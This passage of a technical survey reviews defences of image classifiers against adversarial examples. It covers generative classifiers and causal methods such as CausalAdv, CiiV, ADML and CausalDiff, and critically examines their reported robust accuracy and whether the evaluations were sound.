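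The attacker in these main tests did not know about the detectors. In a further test on MNIST, the attack also tried to keep the detection score low. Detection rates fell, but the classifier labelled more images correctly. At one setting, it labelled 71% of the attacked images correctly and logit detection caught 22% of the successful attacks, so about 22% of all the images got past both, compared with 6% when the attack ignored the detector. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma still concluded that the attack could not beat the classifier and detector together, because the classifier's accuracy had risen. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues later beat both in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020).

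*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known early result for generative classifiers. Its model, ABS (analysis by synthesis), has a separate generative model for each digit. For every new image, ABS searches each of the ten models for the style that gives the highest ELBO, starting from the best of 8,000 random styles. This is close to the search through possible causes that Kilbertus and colleagues recommend. The table shows accuracy, counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack that Schott and colleagues tried. Binary ABS first turns every pixel fully black or white.

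| Attack budget | Ordinary network | Adversarial training | ABS | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance of 1.5 | 8% | 35% | 80% | 39% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 (L∞) | 0% | 88% | 8% | 77% |
| 12 pixels by any amount (L0) | 19% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

Adversarial training protected the network well only against the type of change used in training. ABS withstood two of the three types, and many of the images that fooled it also looked ambiguous to people.

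ABS also lowers its confidence on images that don't resemble any digit. It adds a small constant to every label's score before turning the scores into probabilities. If an image is very unlikely under all ten digits, the constants dominate and each label gets about 10%. Schott and colleagues started from random noise and changed it to make each classifier as confident as possible. The ordinary and adversarially trained networks classified unrecognisable images as digits with more than 90% confidence, but ABS did not. On CIFAR-10, however, a preliminary version of ABS was only 54% accurate before any attack.

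### Why the success did not carry over to photographs

In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) proved that even a nearly perfect generative classifier may fail to detect attacks. Their counterexample has two classes of points in a high-dimensional space. Nearly all points of class A lie in a thin shell around a ball, and a few lie inside the ball. Class B lies far away, except for an even smaller share inside the ball, so a point in the ball almost certainly belongs to A.

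Suppose a model is perfect for B but spreads A evenly over the ball and the shell. In high dimensions, almost all of the volume is in the shell. With 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and a shell 1% as thick as the ball's radius, the ball holds less than one part in ten trillion of the volume. The model therefore gives A almost no probability in the ball and labels any point there B. An attacker can take an A point from the shell and push it slightly inwards, into the ball. The label becomes wrong while the point's likelihood rises, so the detector does not flag it. The attack works for almost half of all the data, yet the model is nearly perfect by the usual measures because so few real points lie in the ball.

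Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of real images from different classes. The model correctly assigned the MNIST blends much lower likelihoods than real digits, but it assigned the CIFAR-10 blends slightly higher likelihoods than real photographs. The detector flagged none of the CIFAR-10 blends, even with a threshold that flagged 21% of real test images.

Fetaya and colleagues blame image details unrelated to the label. A photograph's log-likelihood runs into the thousands, but with ten labels, a lead of about 14 over every other label is enough to make one 99.999% certain, so a wrong label hardly affects the total. To test this, they replaced the black background of MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 photographs. The classifier still recognised 98% of the digits, but it now assigned blends a higher likelihood than real images, as happened on CIFAR-10.

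A better generative model did not solve the problem by itself. The model in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) reached 95.04% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and correctly gave blends a lower likelihood than real images. Yet PGD with a budget of 8 of 255 levels fooled it on all 216 images they attacked, so the blending problem cannot be the whole explanation. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the distance between pixel values, which works for simple digits, is a poor measure of how similar two photographs look. They also suggest that a robust generative classifier may need a compact description of each image, whereas theirs used as many numbers as the image itself.

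Generative classifiers have since done better on natural images, notably with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reported 75.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. However, according to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, still rely on adversarial training.

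## Training against spurious correlation: CausalAdv and CiiV

Deep CAMA builds a causal model of the image and computes the label from it. CausalAdv and CiiV keep an ordinary image classifier and change its training instead. Both are based on the idea that classifiers learn spurious correlations, which attackers then exploit. In *CausalAdv*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) try to keep the link between an image's style and its label the same under attack. In *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021) train the classifier on randomly masked views of each image to try to stop it from learning spurious correlations at all. They call their method CiiV, short for causal intervention by instrumental variable.

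### The causal graph of CausalAdv

Zhang, Gong and colleagues drew their causal graph from general knowledge about images and attacks, because learning one from photographs is too hard. It has seven variables:

- the content C, such as the shape of a digit
- the label Y, which depends only on C
- the style S, which covers every cause of the image that has nothing to do with the content
- the natural image X, which depends on C and S
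- the weights θ of the network
- the perturbation E, which depends on X, Y and θ
- the perturbed image X̃ = X + E

Because E depends on the label, this graph describes FGSM and PGD more accurately than deep CAMA's does.

The intervention acts on E. Under do(E = 0), the graph produces clean data. To produce attacked data, Zhang, Gong and colleagues leave E variable but replace its equation with the attacker's:

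E_adv = the allowed change E′ that maximises L( h(X + E′; θ), Y )

Here h is the classifier and L is its loss. The resulting distribution of images and labels is the adversarial distribution, P_θ(X̃, Y), where the subscript θ indicates that each network has its own.

### Why the link between style and label changes

Style and label are independent in this graph, but they become dependent once we condition on the image. Suppose content C and style S are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, the label equals C, and the image is a single number, X = C + S. An attacker adds 1 to X when the label is 0 and subtracts 1 when the label is 1.

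| Label | Style | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Among images with the value 1, style 1 always goes with label 0 if the images are clean and with label 1 if they are attacked. The attack reverses the link between style and label without changing the content or the style.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues express this by splitting the label's probability into a sum over styles:

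P(Y | X) = Σₛ P(s | X) · P(Y | X, s)

The same formula holds for the attacked data, with P_θ and X̃. A faint perturbation can hardly change the visible style, so they argue that the first factor stays about the same and the attack must work through the second. This is what happens in the table. They conclude that the network is vulnerable to adversarial attacks because it relies too heavily on the link between style and label.

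A change in the second factor, P(Y | X, s), shows that the relation between pixels and labels has shifted, but not that style is responsible. If every image had the same style, the sum would have only one term and P(Y | X, s) would equal P(Y | X), which an attack could still change.

The link also differs from the spurious correlation between yellow paper and sevens. In the table, a classifier must use the style, because it can recover the content only by subtracting the style from the image. Paper colour and digit were correlated even before conditioning on the image. CausalAdv's graph rules out that kind of correlation by making style and content independent.

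### The alignment loss

CausalAdv trains the network to make the clean and attacked distributions alike:

minimise over θ: d( P(Y | X), P_θ(Y | X̃) ) + λ · Eₛ[ d( P(Y | X, s), P_θ(Y | X̃, s) ) ]

The function d measures the distance between two distributions, Eₛ averages over styles, and λ sets the weight of the second part. Nobody can compute these distributions for photographs, so Zhang, Gong and colleagues replace the distances with ordinary classification losses:

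loss = L( h(X + E_adv), Y ) + γ · L( h(X), Y ) + λ · [ L( g(s(X + E_adv)), Y ) + β · L( g(s(X)), Y ) ]

Here g is a second classifier that predicts the label from the style features s(X). It shares most of its network with h, so training g also changes h.

The training data contain no information about style, so CausalAdv has to construct a style variable, s(X). The network first turns the image into a list of features, and its last layer multiplies them by a matrix to predict the label. CausalAdv treats the result as the content. For the style, it takes the directions in feature space that this matrix maps to zero, and assumes that possible styles follow a normal distribution around them. If the features are also normally distributed, content and style are independent, as the graph requires. But "style" then means the part of the features that the last layer does not use, which may not correspond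 to texture, background or lighting.

The loss trains g to predict the label from the style features on both clean and attacked images. This encourages a consistent link between style and label instead of removing label information from the style features.

When λ and γ are zero, only the first term remains, which is the adversarial training loss of Mądry and colleagues. CausalAdv is therefore a form of adversarial training with an extra classifier. Zhang, Gong and colleagues tested two versions. CausalAdv-M adds the λ term to Mądry's loss, and CausalAdv-T adds it to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that encourages similar outputs for clean and attacked images.

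### What the extra term gains

The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-18 at its best point in training, with an attack budget of 8 of 255 levels and 20 attack steps.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, C&W | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.6% | 51.9% | 51.0% | 25.2% |
| CausalAdv-M | 80.4% | 54.4% | 52.5% | 27.6% |
| TRADES | 81.4% | 53.6% | 51.4% | 27.9% |
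| CausalAdv-T | 81.2% | 54.6% | 53.0% | 28.6% |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 labels. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the gains against PGD were below one percentage point.

The extra term helped more when training continued past the point of highest robust accuracy. After that point, adversarially trained networks often lose robust accuracy while still improving on clean images, a problem called robust overfitting. By the end of training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD had fallen to 46.4% with plain adversarial training but was still 51.8% with CausalAdv-M.

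Some choices make the headline figures look better. The derivation uses a linear g, but the 54.4% for CausalAdv-M matches the version with a neural network as g; the linear version reached 53.4%. Zhang, Gong and colleagues tried five values of λ on CIFAR-10. The published value gave the highest accuracy under PGD, though all five beat plain adversarial training.

CausalAdv classifies without randomness, so gradient masking is less of a concern. Adding the alignment loss to PGD's objective lowered accuracy only from 51.8% to 51.7%. Running ordinary PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered it to 48.1%, so the 20-step results are somewhat too high. AutoAttack gives better evidence because it combines four attacks that need no tuning (two versions of PGD, the Square attack, and FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change). Under AutoAttack on a larger network, CausalAdv-M had 51.6% accuracy,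 compared with 49.6% for plain adversarial training, and CausalAdv-T had 54.1%, compared with 52.5% for TRADES.

The extra term therefore adds about two points against a strong attack, on datasets that Debbi criticises for containing only small images. The causal reasoning may not explain this gain, because a second classifier on an arbitrary part of the features might also have helped, and Zhang, Gong and colleagues do not report that comparison.

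### Instrumental variables

CiiV assumes that a hidden confounder U influences both the image X and the outcome Y. Because U is hidden, researchers can't compare only cases with the same U, but they can use an instrumental variable to estimate the effect of X on Y.

Kim, Lee and Ro (2023), in *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, explain the idea with the economist David Card's work on education and earnings. Ability may increase both, so comparing people with more and less education exaggerates the benefit of studying. Card used the distance between home and the nearest college as the instrument. In this invented example, each year of education adds 2 (thousand dollars) to earnings and high ability adds another 6:

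| Home | Ability | Years of education | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from a college | Low | 12 | 44 |
| Far from a college | High | 14 | 54 |
| Near a college | Low | 14 | 48 |
| Near a college | High | 16 | 58 |

A straight line through these four points rises by 3.5 per year of education, which is too much. Now compare the two places. People near a college average 15 years of education and earn 53, and people far from one average 13 years and earn 49. Both places have the same mix of abilities, so the difference in education must have caused the difference in earnings:

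effect = (53 − 49) / (15 − 13) = 2

This works under three conditions. The instrument must change X (relevance), be independent of U (independence), and influence Y only through X (exclusion). Suppose towns with colleges also pay everyone 3 more. The difference in earnings is then 7, and the estimate is 7 / 2 = 3.5, as wrong as the straight line's estimate. Researchers usually can't confirm exclusion from the data alone, so they have to argue for it.

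### Random views as the instrument

Tang and colleagues use random masks as their instrument, inspired by the human eye, which sees sharply only at the centre of its gaze. CiiV creates a view of an image as follows:

1. Pick one of nine points, spread evenly over the image, as the centre of gaze.
2. Shift the brightness by a random amount between −0.9 and 0.9 and set negative values to zero. Do this three times.
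3. Keep each pixel with a probability that falls with its distance from the centre, and black out the rest.
4. Average the three masked copies.

Each mask r has a coverage αᵣ, the share of pixels it keeps. Tang and colleagues assume that the effect of the real object on the output grows in proportion to coverage, while the effect of confounding patterns does not:

output for view r ≈ αᵣ · A + B

A is the causal part and B the confounding part. The CiiV loss compares pairs of views, i and j, after multiplying each output by the other view's coverage:

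L_CiiV = Σ ‖ αⱼ · output(i) − αᵢ · output(j) ‖

The causal part cancels, leaving (αⱼ − αᵢ) · B. For example, if one view covers 50% of the image, another covers 25%, and A = 8, then B = 0 gives outputs of 4 and 2 and a loss of |0.25 × 4 − 0.5 × 2| = 0. With B = 2, the outputs are 6 and 4, and the loss is |0.25 × 6 − 0.5 × 4| = 0.5. Training adds this loss, multiplied by a weight β, to the usual classification loss. In practice, CiiV applies it to the network's features rather than its final scores.

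Tang and colleagues illustrate the theory with an artificial dataset of triangles, squares and circles scattered with small coloured blocks. Each block has an 80% chance of being blue in a triangle image, green in a square image and red in a circle image. PGD attacks mostly recoloured the blocks when aimed at an ordinary network, but changed the shapes when aimed at a CiiV network. This contrast matches the theory's prediction, although the evidence consists of example images and the attack budget was 128 of 255 levels, far above the usual 8.

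### Whether the masks are a valid instrument

The masks satisfy two of the three conditions. They change the image, and CiiV samples them without using the image, so they cannot depend on a hidden confounder.

Exclusion is doubtful, because a mask covers confounding patterns as well as the object. Tang and colleagues address this by assuming that causal features are large structures that change steadily from mask to mask, while adversarial patterns are small and break down when masked. They acknowledge that this limits the method to fragile confounders. Yellow paper, for instance, fills the whole image, so its contribution grows with coverage as a real object's does, and the CiiV loss would not penalize it. The blocks in the artificial dataset are 4 pixels wide in 64-pixel-wide images, so they fit the assumption unusually well.

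A more basic problem is that neither definition of Y suits an instrumental-variable estimate. Living near a college changes how long people study and therefore what they earn, but masking part of a dog photograph does not change its correct label. If Y is the correct label, the estimated effect of the image is therefore zero. Tang and colleagues define Y as the network's prediction, which does change. But a trained network computes its prediction from the pixels alone, so a hidden factor can influence it only through the image, and there is no confounding to remove. Spurious patterns in the training data do affect the weights, but the weights are the same for every view. CiiV's loss is easier to justify as a penalty on inconsistent responses than as an instrumental-variable estimate.

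*An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) indicates how much protection such training might give. It proves, for a linear model, that a regression modelled on instrumental variables minimises the worst-case error over interventions that shift the input by a limited amount, and only in directions in which the instrument already moves it. By analogy, masks would protect against changes that resemble masking. PGD can shift the input in other directions, which the theorem does not cover.

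### CiiV's robust accuracy

Tang and colleagues tested CiiV with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet whose images they reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The perturbation budget was 8 of 255 levels, and PGD ran for 10 steps.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | mini-ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
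| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Randomised smoothing | 83.4% | 47.1% | 40.1% | 18.5% | 6.9% |
| Adversarial training | 83.9% | 47.2% | 43.2% | 20.0% | 13.5% |
| CiiV | 86.9% | 50.8% | 43.2% | 23.1% | 8.7% |
| CiiV with adversarial training | 81.4% | 59.7% | 54.2% | 32.0% | 19.3% |

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the image several times and combines the predictions. CiiV matched adversarial training on CIFAR-10 without training on adversarial inputs, which would be a considerable achievement if the figures hold. It did clearly worse on mini-ImageNet.

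Most of the gain comes from the random views. On CIFAR-100, a network trained on the views without the CiiV loss had 18.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding the loss, which is the part of the method with a causal derivation, raised accuracy by less than five points, about a fifth of the method's total robust accuracy on that dataset.

### Whether the randomness hides successful attacks

CiiV's masks and brightness shifts make the gradient random, which is one form of gradient masking. An attacker computes a step for one view, and the network then classifies another. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes the remedy, called expectation over transformation: at every step, the attacker averages the gradient over many random transformations t,

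∇ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ f(t(x)) ]

and follows the average. Tang and colleagues do not mention such averaging in any of their tests.

The evaluation did include the checks that Carlini and colleagues recommend. PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM did, accuracy under PGD fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew, and adding steps beyond about 100 made little further difference. These results rule out complete gradient masking, but an attack can pass all of these checks and still miss many adversarial inputs within the normal budget.

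The tests of CiiV with gradient-free attacks provide little evidence that it is robust. CiiV kept 86.8% accuracy against SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, even with a budget of 16 levels. But SPSA was too weak to be a good test, since the ordinary network also kept 68.6% against it, after PGD had reduced that network to 0.04% with half the budget. Tramèr and colleagues raised a related objection to another defence with random masks. They pointed out that attacks based only on a network's outputs do poorly against random defences in general, and that restarting an attack many times is usually not enough if each step ignores the randomness.

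CiiV's robust accuracy also rises with the amount of randomness, which increases as fewer brightness-shifted copies are averaged per view. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 37.9% with five copies, 43.2% with three and 57.3% with one, while clean accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.4%. Heavier noise may mask the perturbation, but it would also make the gradient less reliable, and these tests don't show which effect explains the higher robust accuracy.

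Three things suggest that the masking is limited. The random layer is differentiable, so gradients can pass through it. Each PGD step uses a different view, which partly averages over the randomness. Training also pushes the network to respond to all views in a regular way, so the gradients for different views may be largely similar.

No later test has settled the question. Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, ran CiiV again on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, an older network, and measured 26.3% under AutoAttack. The figure may be lower because the network changed, and their AutoAttack consisted of the same standard attacks. *DRIFT* (2025) tested other defences that transform the image against attackers who average. The robust accuracy of JPEG compression and of BaRT, which applies random transformations, dropped close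 to zero on all four networks. CiiV's 43.2% is best read as an upper limit until someone repeats the test with averaging.

### Later instruments and causal estimates

Hua and colleagues' method, CausalIB, places the instrument inside the network instead of in the image. It adds random noise to the last layer's features and penalises differences in how strongly the output responds to different noise samples. It combines this penalty with an information bottleneck, which trains the features to keep information about the label and discard other information about the image. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, CausalIB reached 28.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 18.6% for a bottleneck without the causal penalty. Under PGD, it reached 35.9%, far below the 61.2% achieved by adversarial training. Hua and colleagues concede that their linear causal model cannot accurately describe highly nonlinear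 networks.

Kim and colleagues used the change that an attack causes in a network's features as the instrument. One model is trained to find features that lead to the correct label, while an opposing model is trained to generate the worst cases. Adversarial training then pulls the features of attacked images towards those the first model found. Across 15 combinations of network and training method on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.6 to 3.9 percentage points.

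Unlike Tang and colleagues, they measured whether their instrument met the conditions. Relevance was easy to show, with correlations between 0.7 and 0.9. To test exclusion, they fed the difference alone into the rest of the network. Accuracy was 0.0%, which they took as a sign that the difference does not help predict the label. But random guessing among ten labels would be right 10% of the time, so a score of zero means that the difference points systematically away from the correct label, as expected of an attack designed to do that. In CausalAdv's graph, too, the perturbation depends on the label. The instrument is therefore not independent of the outcome, even if the training procedure helps.

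Similar doubts apply to any instrument that a network constructs. *Towards causal effect estimation with learned instrument representations* (2026) develops a method for extracting instruments from data, but warns that if the data contain no true instrument, "any empirical success should be viewed cautiously".

*Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerability through Causal Parameter Estimation by Adversarial Double Machine Learning* (Lee, Kim and Ro, 2023) uses double machine learning instead of an instrument. Double machine learning estimates the effect of a treatment, such as a drug dose, by using one model to predict the outcome from the patient's characteristics and another to predict the dose. It then estimates the effect from the errors in both sets of predictions. In the paper's version, ADML, the perturbation is the treatment and the network's prediction is the outcome.

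The full estimate takes too much computation, so ADML reduces it to a weight on the training loss. It selects the attacks that fooled the network and multiplies the loss for each by

τ = 1/p − 1

where p is the network's confidence in the wrong label. An attack that succeeds with a confidence of 0.5 gets a weight of 1, and one that succeeds with 0.9 gets a weight of 0.11. Training thus concentrates on mistakes about which the network was unsure.

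ADML's gains are much larger than CausalAdv's. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ADML raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.5% to 55.6% and slightly improved clean accuracy. With VGG16, it gained 13.6 points against PGD but only 8.2 against AutoAttack, a stronger attack, so some of its apparent robustness probably reflects gradients that are harder to follow. The gain depends on using separate parts of the data for the two stages, a technique from double machine learning. Without it, the ResNet-18 reached only 51.0%.

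Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CausalPC*, turned to point clouds, the sets of points in space that laser scanners produce. Their method uses front-door adjustment, which measures an effect through an intermediate step that the hidden confounder does not directly influence. Here that step is the object's overall structure, Z. CausalPC extracts Z from a sample of widely spaced points, reconstructs several versions of the cloud at random and averages the predictions:

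P(Y | do(X = x)) ≈ average over structures z and reconstructions x′ of P(Y | z, x′)

On ModelNet40, a standard set of object shapes, the accuracy of the classifier DGCNN under attack rose from 29.2% to 72.0%, compared with 42.4% for the best competing defence. The adjustment assumes that the confounder, which includes the attacker's changes, affects the structure only through the points. But Huang and colleagues extract the structure from the attacked cloud, so a change that survives the extraction still reaches the classifier. The question about averaged gradients also applies to the random reconstruction, as it does to CiiV's masks.

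### How the figures compare with later classifiers

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that RobustBench's rankings allow perturbations of up to 8 of 255 levels for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet. By 2024, the top entries scored roughly 74% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, CausalAdv-T reached 54.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, CiiV with adversarial training 54.2%, and the best ADML network 63.1%. The leading classifiers use different networks and training data, so the gap between them and these methods does not measure the value of the causal terms. But given that gap, a gain of two points over a baseline of about 50% is weak evidence about whether the same term would still help today's best models.

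### No detection flag

CausalAdv, CiiV, CausalIB, ADML, CausalPC and the method of Kim and colleagues return a class label for every input, attacked or not. They don't flag attacked inputs, so they have no detection rate or false positive rate.

CiiV could most easily be turned into a detector. Its loss does not use the label, so a defender could compute it for a new image and flag the image if the responses to its views are too inconsistent. This detector would resemble the masking detectors and could have the same trouble with small or partly hidden objects. Training also lowers this loss, so clean and attacked images may have similar scores. Tang and colleagues do not test such a score.

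## CausalDiff: separating causes of the label with a diffusion model

CausalAdv treats the features that the network's last layer doesn't use as the style of an image. *CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a generative model with one hidden factor for the features that determine the label and another for everything else. The method cleans a suspect image, searches for the values of the two factors that best explain the cleaned version, and predicts the label from the first factor alone.

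### Diffusion models as defences

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes an image x₀ with random noise ε, and a network learns to estimate the noise from the mixture:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

loss = average of ‖ ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t) ‖²

The timestep t sets the amount of noise, typically from almost none at t = 1 to almost pure noise at t = 1,000. The trained network can generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. Its loss also gives a lower bound on an image's likelihood under the model, and this bound is higher when the network predicts the noise added to the image more accurately.

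DiffPure, the best-known defence of this kind, adds noise to a suspect image and then removes it, in the hope of removing the attack too. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *ADBM* that too little noise leaves the attack in place and too much destroys the picture. CausalDiff instead cleans an image by adjusting its pixels to raise the likelihood bound.

### The two hidden factors

In CausalDiff's causal graph, a factor S causes both the label Y and the image X, while a factor Z affects only the image:

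p(s, y, z, x) = p(s) · p(y | s) · p(z) · p(x | s, z)

For a photograph of a horse, S should cover the eyes, ears and mouth, and Z should cover the background and the colour of the coat. Z should also capture the changes made by an attack, since they alter the image but not what it shows. In CausalDiff, S is a cause of both the label and the image, whereas in deep CAMA the label is itself a cause of the image.

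The diffusion network receives s and z as extra inputs. At each layer, z scales the activations and s shifts them.

### The causal information bottleneck

The training objective uses mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. If S determined which of ten equally common labels an image has, I(Y; S) would be 3.32 bits. Training maximises

I(X; S, Z) + I(Y; S) − I(S; Z) − λ · I(X; S, Z)

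- I(X; S, Z) rewards factors that together contain enough information to redraw the image. In practice, this becomes the diffusion loss with s and z as inputs.
- I(Y; S) rewards an S that predicts the label, through an ordinary classification loss.
- −I(S; Z) penalises information that the two factors share. A small extra network learns to predict s from z, which gives an estimate of the overlap.
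- −λ · I(X; S, Z) is the bottleneck. It discourages the factors from storing every detail, by keeping an encoder's estimates of s and z close to a standard normal distribution.

The first and last terms both contain I(X; S, Z), with opposite signs. Their sum would be (1 − λ) · I(X; S, Z), so the bottleneck would have little effect at the published λ of 0.01. Zhang, Chen and colleagues approximate each term with a different bound, so the two do not simply cancel.

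This objective differs from an ELBO for the same graph in its penalty on information shared between S and Z. S and Z are independent in the graph, so the penalty there is zero, but the factors a network learns may be dependent. CausalIB, the 2022 method with a similar name, instead penalised uneven responses to noise.

### From a suspect image to a label

CausalDiff classifies an image in three stages:

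1. It cleans the image in five gradient steps. Each step adds a little noise, with a timestep chosen at random from the first 50, and changes the pixels so that the network predicts this noise better.
2. An encoder makes a first guess at s and z from the cleaned image. Ten more gradient steps adjust both factors, but not the image, so that the diffusion network explains the image better. Each step averages over ten timesteps.
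3. A classifier predicts the label from s and ignores z.

The same network does the first two stages. During training it sometimes receives neither s nor z, so it also learns to model images without them.

### Results on three datasets

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested CausalDiff on 512 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images, using two attacks, AutoAttack and StAdv. AutoAttack ran under two separate limits, a change of 8 out of 255 levels per pixel and an L2 distance of 0.5. StAdv shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their colours. The researchers call these attacks unseen because CausalDiff trains only on clean images.

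| Defence | Clean | AutoAttack, L∞ | AutoAttack, L2 | StAdv | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarial training against L∞ | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% | 47.85% |
| Robust diffusion classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% | 82.38% |
| CausalDiff | 90.23% | 83.01% | 86.33% | 89.84% | 86.39% |

The robust diffusion classifier, a 2023 method by Chen, Dong and colleagues, also combines cleaning with Bayes' rule. CausalDiff's average is 4.01 points higher, mostly because of its gain on the L∞ attack. Adversarial training did well against attacks like those used in training but almost completely failed against StAdv.

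Some of the comparison figures differ greatly from earlier ones. CausalAdv-T scores 8.76% under AutoAttack here, but its developers measured 54.1% at the same perturbation budget. Zhang, Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference.

On CIFAR-100, CausalDiff's accuracy under attack was 56.25%, 3.13 points higher than the robust diffusion classifier's, but this figure comes from a single attack. Its clean accuracy was 65.62%, compared with 80.47% for the robust diffusion classifier. With 512 images, the lead under attack amounts to 16 images, and the standard error of each figure is about two points. The sample may have been smaller, because all the diffusion results in this comparison are multiples of 1/128. With 128 images, the lead would be four images.

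On German traffic signs, CausalDiff averages 82.62%, which is 4.93 points above the best earlier defence. That average includes fog, which is not an attack. Under the two versions of AutoAttack alone, CausalDiff averages 80.86%, a lead of about 3.2 points.

### What the causal separation adds

A NeurIPS meta-reviewer called the causal side of deep CAMA, the earlier classifier by Zhang and colleagues, "somewhat decorative". CausalDiff's ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, help to check whether the same is true of CausalDiff.

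| Version | Clean | AutoAttack, L∞ | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.23% | 83.01% | 86.39% |
| Cleaning and an ordinary classifier | 83.20% | 74.61% | 77.48% |
| Factor search without cleaning | 91.21% | 69.14% | 81.77% |
| Factor search, no penalty on shared information | – | 65.04% | – |
| Encoder's first guess only | 91.99% | 0.00% | – |

The factor search adds about nine points to the average, but it combines a generative model, an optimisation at test time and the split into S and Z. The penalty on shared information, which is only one part of the split, adds 4.1 points, or 21 of the 512 images, compared with the version without it. A comparison with a model that has a single hidden factor and uses the same search would show how much the whole split contributes, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested such a model only on artificial data.

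They generated those data from the assumed graph, with eight numbers each for s and z, so the test favours their method. An ordinary classifier's accuracy dropped to 0% under PGD at a budget of 1.2. At a budget of 6.4, the model with one factor still had 61.4% accuracy and the model with two had 71.8%. Even in this favourable test, most of the gain came from inferring hidden factors, and a smaller part came from separating them.

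Training with the full causal objective produced an encoder whose s gives the right label for 92% of clean images but for none under AutoAttack. The objective therefore did not make s robust, so the robustness must come from the search. Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest that the encoder fails under attack because it models the surroundings of each image imprecisely.

That is surprising, because the search seems too short to do much. Ten steps at the published rate of 0.00001 move each number in s by about a ten-thousandth of its average gradient, or a few times that with momentum. Unless the gradients are very large, s stays close to the encoder's guess. Yet accuracy under attack rises from 0% to 69%. Either the gradients are very large, or the search makes the attack harder to compute without making s much more reliable. Measuring how far s moves would help distinguish these explanations.

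The StAdv results raise a similar question. Without cleaning, accuracy was 91.21% both on clean images and under StAdv, so 100 steps of the attack caused no net change in accuracy.

### The cost of classifying and attacking

Classifying one image takes 4.97 seconds on an A6000 graphics card, about 450 times as long as an ordinary network of the same type as the encoder takes. The factor search accounts for nearly all of that time. Cleaning the image and then running an ordinary classifier takes 0.29 seconds.

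The amount of computation required also limits how thoroughly anyone can test the defence. Li, Sun and colleagues recommend 200 attack steps for diffusion defences, with the gradient averaged over 20 random runs at each step. For CausalDiff that means 4,000 runs per image, which at 4.97 seconds each would take five and a half hours, excluding the gradient computation. At that rate, 512 images would take about 118 days on one GPU. Processing many images at once would shorten this, but such heavy computation is typical. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports about 2,000 GPU hours for one limited attack on a diffusion defence.

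Zhang, Chen and colleagues correctly ran AutoAttack's gradients through the cleaning, factor search and classifier. They mention averaging over random runs only for a different attack, BPDA, under which CausalDiff kept 88.48% accuracy. BPDA runs the real defence forwards but computes gradients as if cleaning had left the image unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this works against simple filters but poorly against diffusion models, which noticeably alter even clean images. The 88.48% is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than the 83.01% under AutoAttack, though AutoAttack also tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models, according to *AMRM-Pure* (2026).

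### Gradients through a search

A defence that optimises something at test time can hide its weaknesses by accident. Suppose the image is a single number x, and the defence infers a factor s by starting at 0 and taking one step of size 0.5 down the gradient of (s − x)². The gradient is 2(s − x), so

s = 0 − 0.5 · 2(0 − x) = x

If an attacker raises x by 0.1, s also rises by 0.1. But a program that stores the gradient as a plain number doesn't record how the gradient depends on x, so it computes that changing x has no effect on s. To avoid this, the attack has to differentiate the gradient, which requires second derivatives that common software omits by default.

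In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) found this error in the evaluation of CLIPure, a later defence by five of the six researchers behind CausalDiff. CLIPure cleans an image's representation in CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. *CLIPure* (2025) reports 91.1% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. With the missing derivatives restored, accuracy fell to 0.0%, and the accuracy of a second version fell from 88.0% to 0.0%.

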